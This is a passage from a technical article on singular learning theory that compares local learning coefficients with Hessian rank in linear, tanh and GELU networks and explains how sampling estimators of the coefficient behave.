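| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The three numbers are equal only when the target needs both hidden units. Using λ to choose the rank is circular, because λ depends on the rank of the target, which is unknown. Drton and Plummer's criterion deals with this by averaging over the possible ranks, with weights that depend on the data.

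Muta and Imaizumi use λ to bound the gap between training error and true error near a minimum. The main term of their bound is proportional to √(2λ/n), so it is smaller near the first and third minima than near the second. They first prove a bound using the Hessian rank r, then replace r with 2λ, which is at least as large. At the third minimum, keeping r = 12 instead of 2λ = 14 would make the main term 7% smaller.

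That doesn't make the rank a better measure of what the network has to learn, because the bound also has a term proportional to δ², where δ is the radius of the neighbourhood. This term accounts for the spare unit's effect and doesn't shrink as n grows.

### Three layers

Muta and Imaizumi's second example is a linear network with three weight matrices, W_out W_hid W_in x. It has 5 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units, and one output, so d = 15 + 6 + 2 = 23. The target is zero. At each of their three minima, one matrix is zero and the other two have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table also includes the point where all three matrices are zero.

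| Minimum | r | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_out = 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| W_hid = 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| W_in = 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Near the first minimum, the product W_hid W_in keeps its full rank of 2. The loss is then between constant multiples of |W_out|², a sum of two squares, so λ = 1. (Muta and Imaizumi print ½ for this value, but their formula, half the number of entries in W_out, gives 1. A value of ½ would also violate their own theorem, because the Hessian rank is 2.)

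When W_hid = 0, the single output depends on only one combination of the rows of W_hid, a vector with three entries. When W_in = 0, it depends on one combination of the rows of W_in, a vector with five entries. The loss is comparable to a sum of three squares in the first case and five in the second, and half the Hessian rank equals the local learning coefficient in both.

Half the Hessian rank does not equal λ when all three matrices are zero. The loss there is of sixth order, so the Hessian is zero, but λ is 1. λ is at most 1 because minima with W_out = 0 and the other two matrices small but of full rank lie arbitrarily close. It is at least 1 because Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks gives 1 as the smallest coefficient at any exact minimum of this network.

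### Deeper linear networks

Aoyagi's formula starts from the same term as before, ½ρ(m₁ + m₂ − ρ), and adds a contribution from the spare units. Subtract ρ from the width of every layer, including the input and output layers, and call the results spare widths. Only the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers matter, where ℓ is chosen so that the sum S of their spare widths is at least ℓ times each of them and less than ℓ times every other spare width. Let a be S minus the largest multiple of ℓ below S. The spare contribution is

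(S² + a(ℓ − a))/(4ℓ) − ¼ · (sum of the squared spare widths of those layers),

and the multiplicity is m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

When the network has widths 4, 3 and 4 and the target is zero, all three layers count, so S = 11, ℓ = 2 and a = 1. The formula gives 122/8 − 41/4 = 5, as before, with m = 2. If any layer has exactly ρ units, the spare contribution is zero, however wide the other layers are. Adding a bias to every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs.

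Depth has surprisingly little effect. The next table is for networks with 10 units in every layer, a target of zero and all weights at zero.

| Weight matrices | r/2 | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 37.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 1 | 250 |
| 10 | 0 | 27.5 | 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 0 | 27.5 | 901 | 5,000 |

λ stops changing once there are at least as many matrices as units per layer. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, derive this from a simpler description of Aoyagi's result. The smallest λ is half the codimension of the set of minima, where the codimension is d minus the dimension of the set's largest piece. For the 26-parameter network, the largest piece has dimension 12, so the codimension is 14 and λ = 7.

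They also found that, for a zero target, the smallest λ doesn't depend on the order of the layer widths. It is 5 for both widths 3, 4 and 4 and widths 4, 3 and 4, although the first network has 28 parameters and the second has 24.

For most models, half the codimension of the set of minima is only an upper bound on λ. The loss u² + s⁴ has a single minimum in two dimensions, so half the codimension is 1, but λ = ¾. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call linear networks "mildly singular" because their λ equals the bound. They expected this equality to hold at each minimum, with the codimension taken from the largest piece of the set of minima that passes through it. Hitchcock and Hoogland state a version of this for networks whose layers all have the same width, and use it to test sampling estimates of λ.

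An estimate has to be tested against the coefficient at the same minimum, because Aoyagi's value is the smallest coefficient across all the minima. At the second minimum of the 26-parameter network, the coefficient is 10.5, so a correct estimate would look 50% too high if compared with Aoyagi's value of 7. Hitchcock and Hoogland also caution against extrapolating from linear networks, because other models can have more severe kinds of degeneracy.

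## A tanh network with redundant hidden units

A linear network with one input and one output can only adjust the slope of a line, so λ is ½ at every minimum, no matter how many hidden units the network has. A nonlinear activation lets each hidden unit add a curve of a different shape, and λ then grows slowly with the number of units.

Consider a network with one input, H hidden units and one output, which predicts

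f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H tanh(b_H x).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. Each of the H hidden units has an incoming weight b and an outgoing weight a, so the network has d = 2H parameters. Suppose the data are pure noise, so the target is zero and every hidden unit is redundant. The excess loss K is then the average of f(x)², the squared network output, over inputs spread over an interval around zero.

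The minimum under study is the point where all 2H weights are zero. Since tanh z is close to z for small z, f(x) is close to (a₁b₁ + … + a_H b_H)x near this point, and K is close to a constant times (a₁b₁ + … + a_H b_H)². Every term has degree four, so the Hessian is zero at this point, and half its rank is 0 for every H.

### From the loss to a list of conditions

The Taylor series of tanh contains only odd powers:

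tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …

Write S_k for the sum a₁b₁ᵏ + … + a_H b_Hᵏ. Then

f(x) = S₁x − S₃x³/3 + 2S₅x⁵/15 − …,

and the loss is zero exactly when S₁, S₃, S₅ and all the later odd sums are zero. Aoyagi shows that the average of a squared polynomial in x lies between constant multiples of the sum of its squared coefficients, and that the result extends to analytic functions. Constant multiples don't affect λ, so we can replace K by the sum of the squared S's.

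Only the first H of these sums matter, because the later ones are combinations of them. With two units, for example,

S₅ = (b₁² + b₂²)S₃ − b₁²b₂²S₁,

so S₅ is small whenever S₁ and S₃ are. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, proves that dropping such combinations leaves λ unchanged. The title refers to the Vandermonde matrix, a table of successive powers of several numbers, which here are the incoming weights. Mixtures of normal distributions lead to the same kind of sums, but with even powers as well as odd ones.

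With one hidden unit, only S₁ = ab remains, and K is comparable to a²b², the loss of the two-weight network with zero slope. Therefore λ = ½ and m = 2.

### Counting volume for two units

With two hidden units, K is comparable to

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)².

Let all four weights run from −1 to 1, and look at the part of the low-loss set where both incoming weights have size about ε^(τ/2), for some τ between 0 and 1. Three factors determine its volume:

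- The pair (b₁, b₂) covers an area proportional to ε^τ.
- The condition |S₁| < √ε confines (a₁, a₂) to a strip of width about √ε/ε^(τ/2) = ε^((1−τ)/2).
- The condition |S₃| < √ε limits the length of that strip to about ε^((1−3τ)/2). If τ is ⅓ or more, b³ is no larger than √ε and this condition has no effect.

Multiplying the factors adds their exponents, so the total exponent is 1 − τ for τ up to ⅓ and (1 + τ)/2 for larger τ. The smallest exponent, ⅔ at τ = ⅓, gives the largest volume. At ε = 10⁻⁶, this part of the low-loss set has incoming weights of about 0.1 and outgoing weights anywhere along a strip about 0.01 wide.

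This count proves only that λ ≤ ⅔, since some other part of the low-loss set might be larger. Resolution of singularities gives the exact value, which is also ⅔. Aoyagi and Watanabe applied this method to layered networks in *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation*.

λ has the same value at a neighbouring minimum, where it is easier to calculate. There, b₁ and b₂ are still 0, but a₁ and a₂ are non-zero and have different absolute values. Near this point we can use u = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ as a coordinate in place of b₂. When u = 0, the second sum S₃ equals a₁b₁³(1 − a₁²/a₂²), a non-zero multiple of b₁³. K is therefore comparable to u² + b₁⁶, and the sum rule gives λ = ½ + ⅙ = ⅔. The Hessian has rank 1 there, so half the rank is ½, which omits the ⅙ from the sixth-order direction.

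### Any number of units

Aoyagi's 2008 theorem gives the exact coefficient for networks with one input. For one output, tanh units and a zero target, it becomes

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where i is the whole part of √H. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, adds the multiplicity, which is 2 when H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise.

| Hidden units H | r/2 | λ | m | r/2 at typical neighbours with a = 0 | d/2 |
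|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | 2 | ½ | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | ⅔ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

When H is a perfect square, the formula simplifies to λ = ½√H. Between consecutive perfect squares, each added hidden unit raises λ by the same amount, and this amount is smaller in larger networks. For example, the second unit adds ⅙ to λ and the 101st adds 1/42.

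The typical neighbours in the table have outgoing weights that are all zero and incoming weights that are non-zero and differ in absolute value. The curves tanh(b_h x) are then linearly independent, so no outgoing weight's effect on the prediction can be reproduced by changing the others, and the Hessian has rank H. Changing the incoming weights has no effect while the outgoing weights stay at zero. The nearby minima form a smooth surface of dimension H, which matches the number of zero eigenvalues, so λ is exactly H/2.

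Such neighbours exist arbitrarily close to the point where all weights are zero. With 100 units, λ and half the Hessian rank are both 50 at each of these neighbours. At the point itself, λ is 5 and half the Hessian rank is 0. The drop in λ is consistent with the bound from neighbouring minima, since λ can be lower at a special point than at its neighbours but not higher.

Half the codimension of the set of minima equals the smallest λ for linear networks, but it doesn't show the drop either. In a tanh network with 100 units that computes the zero function, a unit can have an incoming or outgoing weight of zero. Several units can also have the same incoming weight and outgoing weights that sum to zero. Each arrangement imposes one condition per unit, so every piece of the set of minima has dimension 100 and half the codimension is 50, ten times λ at the all-zero point.

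### Why small incoming weights make the difference

At the typical neighbours, the 100 curves tanh(b_h x) are independent, so the outgoing weights must satisfy 100 separate conditions. When all the incoming weights are small, every curve is close to a combination of x, x³, x⁵ and a few higher powers. Most of the 100 conditions then hold automatically to within a given tolerance, which leaves the outgoing weights much freer.

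The same effect occurs more weakly when the incoming weights cluster around a non-zero value. By Aoyagi's theorem, groups of units with different absolute incoming weights contribute separately to λ. The next table shows the results for 100 units with all outgoing weights at zero.

| Incoming weights | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All 1 | ½ | 7.29 |
| Fifty 0 and fifty 1 | ½ | 8.73 |
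| All non-zero, with different absolute values | 50 | 50 |

All four minima compute the zero function. Half the Hessian rank is the same in the second and third rows because units with incoming weight 1 all produce the same curve, while those with incoming weight 0 output zero. But splitting the units into two groups still raises λ, since each group has to satisfy its own conditions.

These values describe the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, and even a very small tolerance can be too large to approximate that limit. Suppose there are 100 units, with weights and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The tenth term in the series for f, the x¹⁹ term, then has a typical size of about 0.00004. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ permits a typical error of 0.0001, so the tenth term hardly restricts the weights, and an estimate of λ at that tolerance would tend to be below 5.

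### Buying conditions on a budget

The volume count works for any number H of hidden units. Halving all the incoming weights divides the volume available to them by 2^H. It also divides the sum S_k by 2ᵏ, so if the condition |S_k| < √ε was restricting the outgoing weights, it now allows them 2ᵏ times as much volume. Shrinking the incoming weights therefore enlarges this part of the low-loss set as long as the orders k of the conditions that still restrict the outgoing weights add up to more than H.

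Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turns this trade-off into a general upper bound and describes it as a purchase. (The three layers include the input and the output.) For one input and one output with a zero target, the rule is as follows:

- The budget is H, the number of incoming weights.
- Each condition is an item, and its price is the order of the Taylor term it comes from.
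- The buyer takes the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of the last one, but can't buy more than H items, the number of outgoing weights.
- The number of items bought is an upper bound on 2λ.

The Taylor series of tanh has terms of degree 1, 3, 5 and so on. To bound λ for H hidden units, we take terms in order until their degrees add up to H, using a fraction of the last term if needed, and halve the number of terms taken. With two units, we take the first term and a third of the second, which makes 4/3 terms, so λ ≤ ⅔. With 100 units, we take the first ten terms, because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so λ ≤ 5. In general, the first i odd numbers add up to i², which is why √H appears in Aoyagi's formula.

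The multiplicity is 2 when the number of hidden units is exactly a sum of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1, as in 100 = 1 + 3 + … + 19. With 100 units, the volume count gives the same exponent for every size of incoming weight between ε^(1/42) and ε^(1/38). The contributions from these sizes add up to a logarithmic factor, as those along the arms of the cross did for a²b².

Kurumadani's earlier formula for semi-regular models can't provide this bound because it requires the set of minima to be smooth, and the set isn't smooth at the all-zero point, where several pieces of it meet. Applying the formula at nearby smooth points can give values far above the known coefficients.

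### Other activation functions

The local learning coefficient depends on which terms in the activation's Taylor series at zero are non-zero. From second order on, swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), has only even-order terms. GELU, which is x times the cumulative normal distribution, has non-zero terms of the same orders as swish.

| Activation | Prices | λ for H = 2 | λ for H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, sine or arctangent | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | ⅔ | 5 |
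| Swish or GELU | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | ¾ | at most 5.225 |
| eˣ − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ¾ | 6.82 |
| x − x³/3 | 1, 3 | ⅔ | at most 1 |

The Hessian is zero at the all-zero point for every activation in the table, because each activation's Taylor series starts with a first-order term and the product of an outgoing and an incoming weight has degree two. Half the Hessian rank is therefore zero for all of them and can't distinguish them.

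With two swish units, the conditions are S₁ = 0 and S₂ = 0, whereas two tanh units have S₃ = 0 as the second condition. Shrinking the incoming weights relaxes the condition on S₂ less than it would relax the one on S₃, so it adds less volume. The best choice in the volume count is τ = ½, which gives an exponent of ½ + ¼ = ¾, compared with ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ for tanh.

With two units, the value ¾ is exact for both swish and eˣ − 1. Since S₃ = (b₁ + b₂)S₂ − b₁b₂S₁ and similar identities hold for all higher sums, both losses are comparable to S₁² + S₂², a case Aoyagi's theorem covers. With 100 units, the theorem requires the orders of the terms in the activation's Taylor series to be evenly spaced. Those of swish aren't, so only the upper bound is available for it.

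The last row replaces tanh by the first two terms of its series. With two units this makes no difference, because only the conditions S₁ and S₃ matter anyway. With 100 units, these two conditions together require only 4 of them, so λ is at most 1. More generally, in a network with one input, one output and a zero target, a polynomial activation with S terms keeps λ at or below S/2.

If the activation is a single power xᵏ, one hidden unit can account for 1/k of that term. This gives λ ≤ 1/(2k), which is the exact value for Graziani's one-unit network.

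### Spare units beside a unit that is needed

Most networks with redundant units also have some useful ones. Suppose the target is tanh(x) and the network has four tanh units, one that computes the target and three that are spare. Kurumadani analyses the minimum where all the weights of the spare units are zero.

The useful unit contributes two curved directions, because its two weights change the prediction in independent ways. The Hessian rank is therefore 2, and half of it is 1. The three spare units limit the total order of the tanh expansion terms that count towards the bound to 3. The first-order term counts in full, which leaves 2, so two thirds of the third-order term counts. Each full term adds 1/2, so the spare units add (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6. This gives λ ≤ 1 + 5/6 = 11/6, and Aoyagi's theorem confirms that λ equals this bound.

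Kurumadani also carries out the resolution of singularities for this example. The successive coordinate changes produce six candidate values, two of them equal, and the smallest is the upper bound. Each candidate equals the exponent from the volume count when the spare units' incoming weights have size ε^(τ/2), for a particular τ:

| τ | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 |
| ½ | 2 |
| ⅓ | 11/6 |
| ¼ | 15/8 |
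| ⅕ | 19/10 |
| 0 | 5/2 |

The spare units can also copy the useful one, each with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0. The Hessian rank is still 2, since changing a copy's outgoing weight has the same effect as changing the useful unit's. The Taylor series is now taken around the incoming weight 1, where tanh has terms of every order. The useful unit can make the first-order change itself by adjusting its incoming weight, so the terms left for the spare units have orders 2, 3, 4 and so on. The three spare units can cover orders adding up to 3, which is all of the second-order term and a third of the third-order term. Each full term adds ½ to λ, so λ = 1 + ½ · 4/3 = 5/3.

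Half the Hessian rank is 1 at both minima, but λ is lower at the one where the spare units are copies. With enough data, a Bayesian learner therefore gives more probability to the neighbourhood of that minimum, even though both minima make identical predictions.

With more than nine spare units, λ is lower when their weights are zero than when they are copies. For zero weights, λ rises by 1/2 over the first spare unit, by another 1/2 over the next 3, and by another 1/2 over the next 5. For copies, the corresponding numbers of units are 2, 3 and 4. Both sets add up to 9, so λ is the same for both at nine spare units. After that, the number of units per rise keeps growing by 2 for zero weights but only by 1 for copies. With 100 spare units, λ is 6 for zero weights and 7.36 for copies. Kurumadani uses the upper bounds to find the corresponding tie for swish at 17 spare units. For tanh networks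 with one input, the smaller of the two bounds equals the exact coefficient of the whole network, which is the smallest λ at any of its minima.

### Where the bound is exact

The proof of Kurumadani's bound changes coordinates so that the chosen sums replace some of the outgoing weights. This is possible only where those sums vary independently as the outgoing weights change. If they do so for every non-zero choice of incoming weights, the bound is exact. Otherwise the proof does not cover part of the neighbourhood, and that part could give a smaller exponent.

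Even two tanh units with one input fail this test. The determinant that measures independence is b₁b₂(b₂² − b₁²), which vanishes, for example, when the two incoming weights are equal. Aoyagi's theorem shows that the points where it vanishes give no smaller exponent, so the bound is still exact. The same holds for any number of units with one input, as long as the orders of the activation's Taylor terms are evenly spaced.

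With several inputs, the bound can exceed λ. It is still half the number of Taylor coefficients chosen, but their orders can now add up to at most the total number of incoming weights, and their number can be at most the total number of outgoing weights. Each output has a separate coefficient for every product of inputs of a given order. A network with two inputs, two outputs and two tanh units has four incoming weights and four first-order coefficients, one for each pair of an input and an output. Choosing all four gives λ ≤ 2, but Aoyagi's 2010 bounds for several inputs give λ ≤ 5/3.

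The smaller value comes from settings where the two units have nearly parallel incoming weight vectors. Suppose both vectors have length about ε^(1/6), but the part of the second perpendicular to the first is only about √ε. The exponents for the incoming weights sum to 3 · ⅙ + ½ = 1. Two combinations of the outgoing weights must then be as small as ε^(1/3), which adds ⅔, and the other outgoing weights are free. The total is 5/3. Kurumadani's proof doesn't examine this region because the sums stop varying independently exactly when the vectors are parallel.

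The same gap appears with linear activations. With ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and a zero target, the budget rule gives 50, while the exact coefficient is 37.5.

For larger tanh networks, the budget rule can give a much tighter upper bound on λ than Aoyagi's 2010 bound. Consider a network with two inputs, two outputs and 100 hidden units, so that d = 400 and 200 of the parameters are incoming weights. The Taylor expansion of its output has 4 coefficients of degree 1, 8 of degree 3, 12 of degree 5 and 16 of degree 7. The degrees of these 40 coefficients sum to exactly 200, the number of incoming weights, so the rule gives λ ≤ 40/2 = 20 at the all-zero point. Half the Hessian rank is 0 there and 100 at typical nearby points with zero outgoing weights. Aoyagi's bound for this network is 55, so the budget rule disproves Aoyagi's conjecture that the 2010 bounds were exact.

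The inputs also have to be varied enough for all the conditions to count. Kurumadani proves that inputs with positive density in a region around zero are varied enough, and notes that discrete inputs need separate treatment. For example, if x only takes the values −1 and 1, the loss of the one-input tanh network depends on a single number, a₁ tanh(b₁) + … + a_H tanh(b_H), and λ is ½ for every H. The activation must also be analytic, which excludes ReLU.

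## Networks whose coefficient must be estimated

The exact values for linear and tanh networks were calculated from a known target and known weights at the minimum. For a network trained on real data, the target is unknown, training stops only near a minimum, and nobody knows the coordinates that would resolve its singularities. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ from random samples of nearby parameters. The alternative, counting the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues, requires choosing a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero.

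### How samples reveal the exponent

Measuring the low-loss volume directly is too hard in high dimensions. The sampling method described in *learning coefficient estimation the details* instead draws samples from a probability distribution that has λ as one of its parameters, and estimates λ from their average loss.

Suppose the samples have a density proportional to exp(−τK(w)) near the minimum, with τ large. When the multiplicity m is 1, the volume law implies that the volume with excess loss between K and K + dK is proportional to K^(λ−1) dK. Multiplying by exp(−τK) shows that the samples' excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/τ. So λ is τ times the average excess loss.

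The estimator of Lau and colleagues has the same form:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at the minimum), with β = 1/log n.

Both losses are averages over n data points, and nβ takes the place of τ. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,400.

In a curved direction, K = ½μt², and the samples of t have a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβμ), so the average of nβK is ½ for any μ. In a quartic direction, K = s⁴, and substituting s = (nβ)^(−1/4)S removes nβ from the density. S⁴ then has a gamma distribution with mean ¼, so the average of nβK is ¼ for every n. A direction in which K does not change contributes nothing. For K = u² + s⁴, the contributions add up to ¾, which is the exact coefficient.

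To estimate the coefficient, the samples have to follow the shape of the loss. If they came from a fixed normal distribution with variance σ² in every direction, the average rise in loss would be about ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues. That number depends on how sharply the loss curves, and quartic directions contribute nothing to it at order σ².

When m is above 1, the estimate is too low by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). For the crossing a²b², with samples confined to the square where a and b are both between −1 and 1, the estimate is 0.42 at a million data points, while λ is ½.

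β is chosen to reduce the effect of noise in the data. The loss over n data points differs from its long-run average by roughly √(K/n) at excess loss K, so the noise is largest relative to K near the minimum. With β = 1, the typical sample has an excess loss of about λ/n. Using β = 1/log n raises this to λ log n/n, where the noise matters less. An expansion that Lau and colleagues adapt from Watanabe gives a random error in λ̂ of order √(λ/(2 log n)). At a million data points, this is about 0.5 for λ = 7 and about 43 for λ = 50,000, so the relative error is much smaller for large networks.

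### The localising term

Without a restriction, the samples would wander off along dead directions, perhaps to a different kind of minimum. Lau and colleagues add a penalty on distance from the minimum w*, which makes the density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

In a dead direction, the samples then spread over a distance of about 1/√γ. In a direction with eigenvalue μ, their variance becomes 1/(nβμ + γ), and the contribution to λ̂ becomes

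½ · μ/(μ + γ/(nβ)).

This is half of one term in MacKay's effective dimension, with the cut-off α equal to γ/(nβ). For an exactly quadratic loss, λ̂ is therefore half of MacKay's effective dimension, apart from sampling error, and eigenvalues well below γ/(nβ) contribute little to it.

An eigenvalue equal to the cut-off γ/(nβ) contributes ¼, the same as a quartic direction, so one estimate can't distinguish the two. Repeating the estimate with more data separates them, because the cut-off falls and the curved direction's contribution rises towards ½, while the quartic direction's stays at ¼.

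Raising γ keeps the samples closer to the minimum but also raises the cut-off. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the method recovers the true λ for large n if γ meets certain conditions, but they haven't proved this or identified the conditions.

### Linear networks with up to 100 million parameters

In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) tested the estimator on 545 randomly generated linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution and gave about half of the weight matrices a random rank. They used each network's own outputs as its training data, so its original weights were an exact minimum. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's exact coefficients over the whole range of sizes, both at the original weights and at minima found by stochastic gradient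 descent.

The test compared estimates at one randomly chosen minimum with Aoyagi's value for the smallest coefficient over all exact minima. Lau and colleagues don't expect the two to differ much for linear networks but say they aren't certain. When every matrix keeps its full rank, the narrowest layer has no spare units and λ is exactly half the Hessian rank, so an estimator that detected only second-order effects would pass the test on those networks.

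The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a random walk that starts at the minimum. Each step moves the parameters a little way down the gradient of nβL plus the penalty, using a random batch of data, and then adds normal noise with variance equal to the step size η. The samples need time to spread out. If we ignore the extra noise from using batches, a direction with eigenvalue μ reaches the fraction

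1 − exp(−ηt(nβμ + γ))

of its full contribution after t steps. Sharply curved directions reach it quickly and nearly flat ones slowly, so a short run discounts small eigenvalues even more than the localising term does.

For the largest networks, Lau and colleagues used a million data points, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸, and kept the last tenth of the samples. The table applies the two formulas to these settings.

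| Eigenvalue | Contribution in a very long run | Contribution in 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.033 |
| 0.0001 | 0.44 | 0.0034 |
| 0.00001 | 0.21 | 0.0003 |

The localising term alone puts the cut-off at 0.000014, but the length of the run raises it to about 0.01. Lau and colleagues advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding all earlier samples. They warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be much too low. Steps that are too large make the sampler unstable, so the estimate comes out too high or fails altogether.

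### Five minima of a GELU network

Muta and Imaizumi compared estimates of λ with Hessian eigenvalues in small networks with three inputs and one output. The networks had one hidden layer of 5 units, one hidden layer of 10 units, or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. Instead of training them, Muta and Imaizumi constructed the minima by hand, choosing five parameter settings at which each network computes the zero function. At the first setting, all units in the last hidden layer have outgoing weights of zero. At the second, one of these units has incoming weights of zero instead of outgoing weights of zero, at the third two units do, and so on. The remaining weights are random.

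For the smallest GELU network, which has 20 weights, the exact Hessian rank follows from counting first-order changes in the output. A unit with zero outgoing weight adds 1 to the rank, because changing that weight adds a new curve to the output. Units with zero incoming weights can together add any linear function of the three inputs, which adds 3 to the rank however many such units there are. The ranks at the five minima are therefore 5, 7, 6, 5 and 4.

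At the first two minima, λ is half the Hessian rank, 2.5 and 3.5, because the nearby minima form a smooth surface whose dimension equals the number of zero Hessian eigenvalues. At the third, half the rank is 3 but λ is 3.75. The two units with zero incoming weights have linear effects that cancel for some changes to those weights. These changes still add a quadratic function of the inputs to the network's output, which raises the loss at fourth order. There are three independent directions of this kind, and each adds ¼ to λ.

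Muta and Imaizumi estimated λ with 1,024 random inputs, γ = 1 and 2,500 sampling steps, discarding the first 750. Despite some fluctuations, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues at the GELU minima. The eigenvalues decayed gradually, so the exact rank was hard to determine. They suggest that 2λ̂ could help decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero.

This agreement is partly built into the method. With 1,024 inputs, nβ is about 148, so the localising term puts the cut-off, the eigenvalue that contributes ¼ to λ̂, at 0.0068. With the step size of 0.0003, the formula for short runs raises it to about 0.014. Even for a purely quadratic loss, 2λ̂ would be close to the number of eigenvalues well above that level. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the theorem λ ≥ r/2, which counts every positive eigenvalue, however small. Because it counts them all, the theorem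 can't justify ignoring small ones. The estimate can suggest which to ignore only because the sampling settings already discount them.

### The same test with ReLU

Muta and Imaizumi repeated the experiment with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. They report that the results do not clearly support the bound. Their theorem doesn't cover ReLU's kink at zero, so these results are not a counterexample.

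With one hidden layer, the kink affects four of the five minima. One example is a minimum where one unit has zero incoming weights and another has zero outgoing weight. Changing the first unit's incoming weights to w and the second's outgoing weight to a adds a term to the loss that is proportional to a times the average product of the two units' outputs. As w approaches zero, this average shrinks in proportion to the length of w, at a rate that depends on direction, and it has a pointed tip at w = 0, like a cone. The mixed second derivative in a and w doesn't exist there, so the Hessian isn't defined at such a minimum.

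Software will usually still produce a matrix, because standard packages assign ReLU a slope at zero, normally 0. The theorem does not cover the rank of that matrix, which depends partly on this convention.

### Choosing a cut-off

Computed eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, because of rounding and because training stops short of the minimum. Finding the rank therefore requires a cut-off. If the eigenvalues have a clear gap, any cut-off inside it gives the same rank.

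Lžičař gives the example of a network for addition modulo 7 that applies one shared rule to every input, plus a small correction that breaks the sharing. Its Hessian has a clear gap between the sixth eigenvalue, 0.15, and the seventh, 0.000014, so any cut-off between them gives a rank of 6. But the seventh eigenvalue isn't zero. With γ = 1 and a million data points, it is almost exactly at the sampling estimator's cut-off, so it would contribute about ¼ to the estimate in a long run.

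When the eigenvalues decay gradually, there is no natural cut-off for counting the rank. Suppose a quadratic loss has a Hessian with 20 eigenvalues, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 10⁻¹⁹. The rank is 20 and λ is 10. A cut-off of 3 × 10⁻⁶ gives a rank of 6, and each hundredfold reduction adds 2. With γ = 1, even a very long sampling run gives an estimate of λ of only 2.7 at a million data points and 3.6 at a hundred million, and no realistic amount of data would bring the estimate near 10.

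### Ranks that did not depend on the cut-off

Lžičař trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units on addition modulo 5, 7 and 11. Each network learned to give the correct answer a high probability and every wrong answer the same low probability. Lžičař found that the Hessian ranks didn't change with the cut-off. The next table adds the parameter counts, the value of λ at an exact fit, and the general upper limit.

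| Modulus p | Parameters d | Measured rank r | λ at an exact fit | (d + r)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,189 | 100 | 50 | 1,322 |
| 7 | 5,575 | 294 | 147 | 1,467 |
| 11 | 6,347 | 1,210 | 605 | 1,889 |

The ranks were the same for every random seed and at cut-offs of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ of the largest singular value. Lžičař computed these singular values from the suitably weighted first derivatives of the logits. Their squares are the Hessian eigenvalues, so the cut-offs correspond to 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰ of the largest eigenvalue.

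Each measured rank is the largest possible. There are p² pairs of numbers to add, and each pair has p − 1 independent differences between logits, so the predictions can change in at most p²(p − 1) independent ways. For p = 5 this limit is 25 × 4 = 100, so a stricter cut-off can't raise the rank above 100.

Reaching this maximum also determines λ. If the parameters can change every prediction independently to first order, the nearby minima form a smooth surface of dimension d − r by the implicit function theorem, so λ = r/2. The trained networks only approximated an exact fit, but their average excess loss was at most about 10⁻⁹.

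The ranks don't show that training produced any structure, because Lžičař found the same ranks in untrained networks with random weights for p = 5 and p = 7. When a network doesn't fit the data, the matrix is generally not the Hessian of the loss, but its rank is still the number of independent ways the predictions can change. A table that stores a separate answer for every pair also has rank p²(p − 1), while a network built to apply one shared rule had rank p − 1, which is 4 for p = 5. The two trained networks make nearly identical predictions, but λ is 50 for one and 2 for the other.

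A stable count also does not show that all 100 eigenvalues matter at a realistic sample size. An eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁰ would pass Lžičař's cut-offs if the largest eigenvalue were 1, but it would contribute almost nothing to a sampling estimate at a million data points. A sampling estimate for the first network could therefore be well below 50.

### How much the Hessian reveals about λ

Lucius Bushnaq, who independently proved the upper limit (d + r)/4, argues that the Hessian spectrum can give a good idea of λ, especially when few eigenvalues are zero. Bushnaq would count an eigenvalue as zero if it is too small to matter at a chosen noise scale. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the whole matrix, which has a trillion entries for a million parameters. Standard methods extract eigenvalues from such products.

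Lau, Murfet and Wei take the opposite view, that counting flat directions can't account for the degeneracy of neural networks. They illustrate this with the loss

K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴,

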